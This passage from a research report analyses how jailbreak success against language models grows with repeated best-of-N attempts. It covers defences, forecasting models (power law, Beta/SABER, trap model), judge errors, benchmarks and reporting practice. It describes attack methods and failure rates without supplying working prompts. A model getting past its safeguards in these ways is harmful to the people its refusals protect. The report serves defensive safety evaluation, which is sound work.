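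The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested safety instructions added to the prompt and filters that check a single response and block it if it looks unsafe. They tested these defences against several attacks, including best-of-N jailbreaking with 600 altered recordings per request. The columns for best-of-N and a single-attempt attack seem to be swapped in their results table. The table lists 54.2% for best-of-N and 88.9% for the single-attempt attack, but they write that best-of-N exceeded 60% and the other attack reached about 40%.

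| Success of best-of-N jailbreaking | As labelled | If the columns are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.2% | 88.9% |
| Llama Guard checks the response | 37.8% | 72.9% |
| Safety instructions (AdaShield) | 30.2% | 60.2% |

On either reading, both defences helped, but the attack still often worked. Llama Guard did far better against plain spoken requests, cutting their success from 21.5% to 0.4%. The safety instructions were more effective against best-of-N, but they reduced accuracy on ordinary spoken questions by up to 6.3%. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that current defences make models more robust but less useful on harmless requests.

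Even when the defences failed, they slowed the attack. The average number of attempts before a success rose from 57.7 to 105.5 with the safety instructions, and to 118.1 with a commercial response filter from Microsoft. Peng and colleagues consider attacks with success rates above 60% impractical because they typically take at least 100 seconds per request. That is too long for a live conversation, but it would do little to discourage someone running an automated attack.

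## Measuring risk as the number of attempts grows

A model that resists one attempt at a harmful request may fail on the thousandth, so a safety test should measure how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts, N. Because making thousands of attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, researchers have looked for formulas that predict the success rate at large N from results at small N.

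### What a one-attempt score leaves out

Write θ for the per-attempt success probability of one request, which now varies between requests. The attack success rate is an average over the requests in the test:

ASR@N = average of [ 1 − (1 − θ)^N ].

A one-attempt score gives only the average θ. Putting that average into the simple formula gives the highest ASR@N compatible with the score. ASR@N is lowest when some requests always succeed and the others never do, in which case it stays at the one-attempt score. The true figure can lie anywhere between these two values.

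Llama-2-7B was near the lower extreme in the tests by Beetham and colleagues. The last column of the table shows an invented case in which four of the 104 requests have success probabilities of 45%, 15%, 6% and 1.6%, and the other 100 never succeed.

| Attempts | Simple formula | Observed | Four vulnerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 2.31% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 48% | 3.85% | 3.7% |

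Other combinations of a few vulnerable requests would fit too.

Success rates on a single attempt can also misrank attacks that will be repeated many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One used a model trained to write additions to the request, and the other altered the text at random. The trained model did better on the first attempt, but random alterations had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, random alterations succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%. The trained model worked very often on some requests and almost never on others.

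### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. If the formula holds, plotting the logarithm of the left side against log N gives a straight line with slope −b. For example, their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, give b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. The curve through those two points passes through 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000.

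To test the formula's predictions, they fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). This is accurate enough to be useful, but the success rate may not rise much over this range. On the Claude curve above, it rises by 16 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so an error of 4.4 points would be about a quarter of the increase.

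The forecasts were also consistently too low for models with high final success rates, so a developer who relied on the forecasts would underestimate the risk for the most vulnerable models.

For any positive b, the formula predicts that the success rate approaches 100% as N grows. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually work on any request, but say this needs testing at much larger N. A curve fitted to the average can't show whether it does, because it doesn't distinguish requests with a tiny θ from requests with θ = 0.

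### The Beta model

The Beta model explains the curve by the variation between requests. It assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)·(1−θ)^(β−1). A small α means that many requests are almost impossible to break. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N:

1 − ASR@N = (1/B(α,β)) · ∫₀¹ (1−θ)^N · θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) dθ,

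where B(α,β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1.

When N is large, only requests with θ around 1/N or below contribute much to this integral. For those requests, (1−θ)^N is close to e^(−Nθ) and (1−θ)^(β−1) is close to 1. Substituting t = Nθ brings out a factor of N^(−α) and leaves the integral of t^(α−1)·e^(−t), which is the gamma function Γ(α). Therefore

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−α), with C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β).

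When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals 1 − ASR@N, so the result matches the power law, with a = C and b = α. At lower success rates the two exponents differ. For example, the two Claude results that gave b ≈ 0.28 give an exponent of 0.21 for the unbroken share.

With α = 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by a factor of 10. With α = 0.16, the fitted value for the trained attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the same increase only halves the share. At that rate, raising the success rate from 75% at 1,000 attempts to 95% would take over 20 million attempts. The paper states that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but under its formula, a small α makes risk grow slowly.

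The paper's forecasting method, SABER, makes n attempts at every request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Its best version then starts from the measured success rate at n:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

If 80% of requests are broken within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, for example, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 92%.

The researchers tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests to find the actual success rate at N = 1,000, then predicted it from 100 attempts per request. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that puts each request's observed success rate into the simple formula. The baseline does badly because it predicts that any request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.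 A request with θ = 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

SABER also needs relatively little data. With about 8,000 attempts in total, its average error was 2.1 to 2.3 points, whether the researchers spread the attempts over 40, 80 or 159 requests. With about 800 attempts, the error was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

The Beta distribution passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. Predictions were too low in nine combinations and too high in two, and the largest error was 6 points. The model also assumes that no request is unbreakable (θ = 0). The paper gives a version that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but that share is hard to estimate from a small test, because 100 attempts on a request with θ = 0.1% will all fail 90% of the time, and the request then looks the same as an unbreakable one.

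### The trap model

*Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) argues that the exponent isn't constant. Its model comes from the physics of glasses, in which particles have to cross energy barriers to escape from traps. Each request has a barrier A, and each random alteration of the prompt adds another barrier h. The chance that one response is harmful is

e^(−A − h/T), capped at 1,

where T is the sampling temperature. Averaging over alterations gives each request an effective barrier E, with θ = e^(−E). A barrier of 3 corresponds to a 5% chance per attempt, and a barrier of 7 to about 0.1%.

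The model takes E to follow approximately a normal distribution across requests, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After N attempts, most requests with θ above 1/N have been broken, so the unbroken ones are mainly those with E above log N. Far into the upper tail of the normal distribution, their share falls roughly as

exp( −(log N − μ)² / (2σ²) ).

On a plot of the logarithm of this share against log N, the downward slope at each point is the curve's exponent there. It is about (log N − μ)/σ², so it keeps rising as N grows. Under the Beta model, the share of requests with θ below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α), so the exponent settles at α. The disagreement is therefore about how common nearly unbreakable requests are.

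Measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts and 0.65 at 3,000. With another classifier, Granite Guardian, it rose from 0.33 to 0.89.

A rising exponent could also explain why the other two models tend to underestimate success. A fixed exponent estimated from early attempts would be too small for later ones, so the predicted unbroken share would fall too slowly. The paper that introduced SABER does not establish why SABER underestimates success.

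The main forecasting test used 400 harmful requests and two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It fitted the trap model to 100 altered prompts per request, then used it to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 altered prompts. The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of that share.

| Target and judge | Trap model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
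| Qwen 3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 |

These errors are on a logarithmic scale, while the earlier tests used percentage points. An error of 0.29 means that the predicted share is wrong by a factor of about 2. If 2% of requests are unbroken and the model predicts 4%, the error is large on this scale but only 2 percentage points. The Beta model can therefore do well in its own test and poorly in this one. Percentage points are adequate for estimating the overall success rate, but the logarithmic scale is better for studying the few requests that take the most attempts to break.

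The trap model has five parameters, but with one response per altered prompt, only μ and σ affect the curve. The Beta model also has two parameters, so the trap model's better forecasts are probably not due to extra flexibility. The trap model also did better on requests it hadn't been fitted to. With HarmBench labels, its error was 0.04 for Qwen 3B and 0.07 for Qwen 7B, compared with 0.15 and 0.21 for the Beta model.

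This is good evidence for the shape of the distribution, but weaker evidence for the physical account of barriers. Most of the experiments also altered the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. In a smaller test with character changes like those of Hughes and colleagues, the statistical model fitted the observed success rates to within 1.7 percentage points on average.

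Published tests of the three models cover 2024 systems, GPT-4.1-mini, and open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. All three assume independent attempts, so they don't apply to attacks that revise a prompt after each refusal.

### Why the curve ends in an exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported earlier in 2026 that the power law can give way to a much faster, exponential fall in the unbroken share. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. With P requests,

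1 − ASR@N = (1/P)·[ (1−θ₁)^N + (1−θ₂)^N + … + (1−θ_P)^N ].

Each term falls exponentially, and the term for the hardest request falls most slowly. Suppose that three requests have success probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts, their chances of being unbroken are practically zero, 0.004% and 37%. Almost all of the average now comes from the third request, and every further 1,000 attempts multiply it by about 0.37. In general, the sum approaches

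(1 − θ_min)^N / P,

where θ_min is the success probability of the hardest request. This exponential phase starts at around N = 1/θ_min. It appears in any finite test in which every request can be broken and one is harder than the rest, whatever distribution the requests come from.

A test with more requests will usually include a harder one, so the exponential phase should start later. *Escaping Alignment* confirmed this with random subsets of its 400 requests. A fast exponential end therefore means that the test has no harder requests left, not that the model's defences collapse at some number of attempts. A request outside the test could still take far more attempts to break.

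### Judge errors over many attempts

If a judge misses a share m of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured success probability per attempt is

θ·(1 − m) + (1 − θ)·f.

Missed successes make an attack look slower than it is. If half of all successes are missed (m = 50%) and there are no false alarms, a rare success takes about twice as many attempts to register. False alarms distort the measurement more, because with enough attempts they make every request look as if it had been jailbroken.

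The false-alarm rate can also differ between requests. For *Escaping Alignment*, a person labelled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without seeing the judges' verdicts. The test had produced 4 million responses, and the sample covered every combination of verdicts. The last column leaves out responses the person was unsure about.

| Verdict | Responses in the test | Harmful on human review |
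|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only HarmBench flagged it | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Only Granite flagged it, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite flagged it, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting for the size of each group, 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%. Granite therefore overstates the risk from many requests, and HarmBench makes successful attacks look rarer than they are.

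Applied to 3.8 million responses, the 3% rate in the last row implies that both judges missed about 119,000 harmful responses, four times the roughly 29,000 they caught between them. The estimate rests on only three responses, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (1%) implies about 38,000 missed, which is still more than they caught. The person counted partial or degraded harmful content as harmful, so many of the missed responses may have been of little use to an attacker.

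False alarms can distort the whole curve. For the 20 hardest requests, the exponential phase began at about 110 attempts with Granite's labels but hadn't begun by 10,000 with HarmBench's, where the trap model predicts that it would start at around 20,000. Granite was nearly always wrong on these requests, so the early exponential phase mostly reflects its errors.

False alarms from an automatic grader can also lower the measured success rate. Hughes and colleagues usually stopped attacking a request once their grader flagged a response. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as a failure, even though more attempts might have succeeded. They say this made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off at large N. Resuming the attack after a rejected flag would avoid this but would require a person to review flags during the test.

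### Repeatable successes and repeatable verdicts

A judge that is a language model may also change its verdict when it sees the same response again. *The Great Pretender* measured the effect by counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rated the response harmful ten times in a row. This lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, depending on the attack, target and judge. For PAIR, the automated attack that revises its prompts, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

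When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the rate stayed the same however many verdicts they required, so randomness in the judge caused the whole drop. The paper's introduction says that a higher judge temperature raises measured success by up to 54 percentage points, but the detailed results show that it lowers measured success, in one case from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts required. A decrease makes more sense because a random judge is less likely to return ten identical verdicts. The test used only ten requests, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

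Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts in a row also discards real successes. If a judge flags a harmful response 90% of the time, it will flag that response all ten times only 35% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the randomness while discarding fewer real successes, but neither method corrects a mistake the judge makes consistently.

Whether a prompt works again matters to someone who wants to save or share it, but not to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. A report should therefore give ASR@N separately from the rate at which successful prompts work again.

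### What the text benchmarks measure

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with its own classifier. Its test set has 320 text requests, but many studies of repeated sampling use only the 159 that don't involve copyright or depend on supplied context. The classifier gives each response a yes-or-no verdict. Its instructions rule out vague or very short answers and require actual code when the request is for a program. Hughes and colleagues used the same 159 requests but also counted responses with incomplete information as successes, so two studies that use HarmBench can define success differently.

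JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. The harmless requests test whether a defence also blocks legitimate questions, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. With only 100 harmful requests, each successful attack adds one percentage point to the success rate.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly, Lu and colleagues, accounts for jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing but leave it with a vague or useless answer. It scores refusals as zero and grades other answers by how specific and convincing they are, which measures practical harm better than checking for a list of refusal phrases. However, reporting the highest score from N attempts favours responses that the judge overrated, just as best-of-N sampling favours responses that the reward model overrated.

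Results from any of these benchmarks are specific to the requests, attack and judge used. For example, the α and β of the Beta model would change with a different set of requests, so they aren't fixed properties of the model under test.

### What a sound report states

A report should give N, the number of responses drawn from each prompt and the rule for stopping. It should also give the number of successes for every request, including requests that were never broken. If a request had c successes in n independent attempts, anyone can then estimate its success rate for a smaller N without assuming a model:

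If c of n sampled attempts at an attack succeed, the estimated probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N), for N no larger than n. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that N attempts drawn at random from the n, without replacement, are all failures.

For example, with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is 19%. Averaging these estimates over requests gives the success rate for each number of attempts up to n. Evaluators should label estimates beyond n as forecasts and state the formula and the range of attempts used to fit it.

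The per-request result also depends heavily on a few requests. Breaking four of 104 requests gives a success rate of 3.85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 9.5%. More attempts at the same requests wouldn't narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only 104 requests.

Researchers should also report the target's temperature and maximum response length. In one experiment in *Escaping Alignment*, the share of responses judged harmful rose from 3.1% at a temperature of 0.5 to 5.6% at 1 and 9.8% at 1.5. *The Great Pretender* concludes that researchers need not report temperature, because changing it moved success rates by at most 18 percentage points in no consistent direction. That advice seems wrong, since 18 points is a large difference and the test was small.

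A report should name the exact model used as the judge and give its instructions, temperature and threshold for calling a response harmful. People should check a random sample of the responses the judge accepted and of those it flagged, with extra checks on the hardest requests, where false alarms are most likely to be mistaken for attacks that succeeded only after many attempts.

N alone doesn't measure the resources an attack uses. In the comparison by Beetham and colleagues, preparing 100 prompts took 45 seconds with their own method and 25 hours with an older optimisation attack. A report should therefore include the computation or money spent on preparing prompts, running the target and judging responses, as well as the computation a defence adds to each request.

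Finally, an evaluation of a defence should measure helpfulness with the same settings that produced the attack results, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero at every N. The helpfulness tests should include harmless questions about sensitive subjects, since ordinary questions may rarely trigger the defence.
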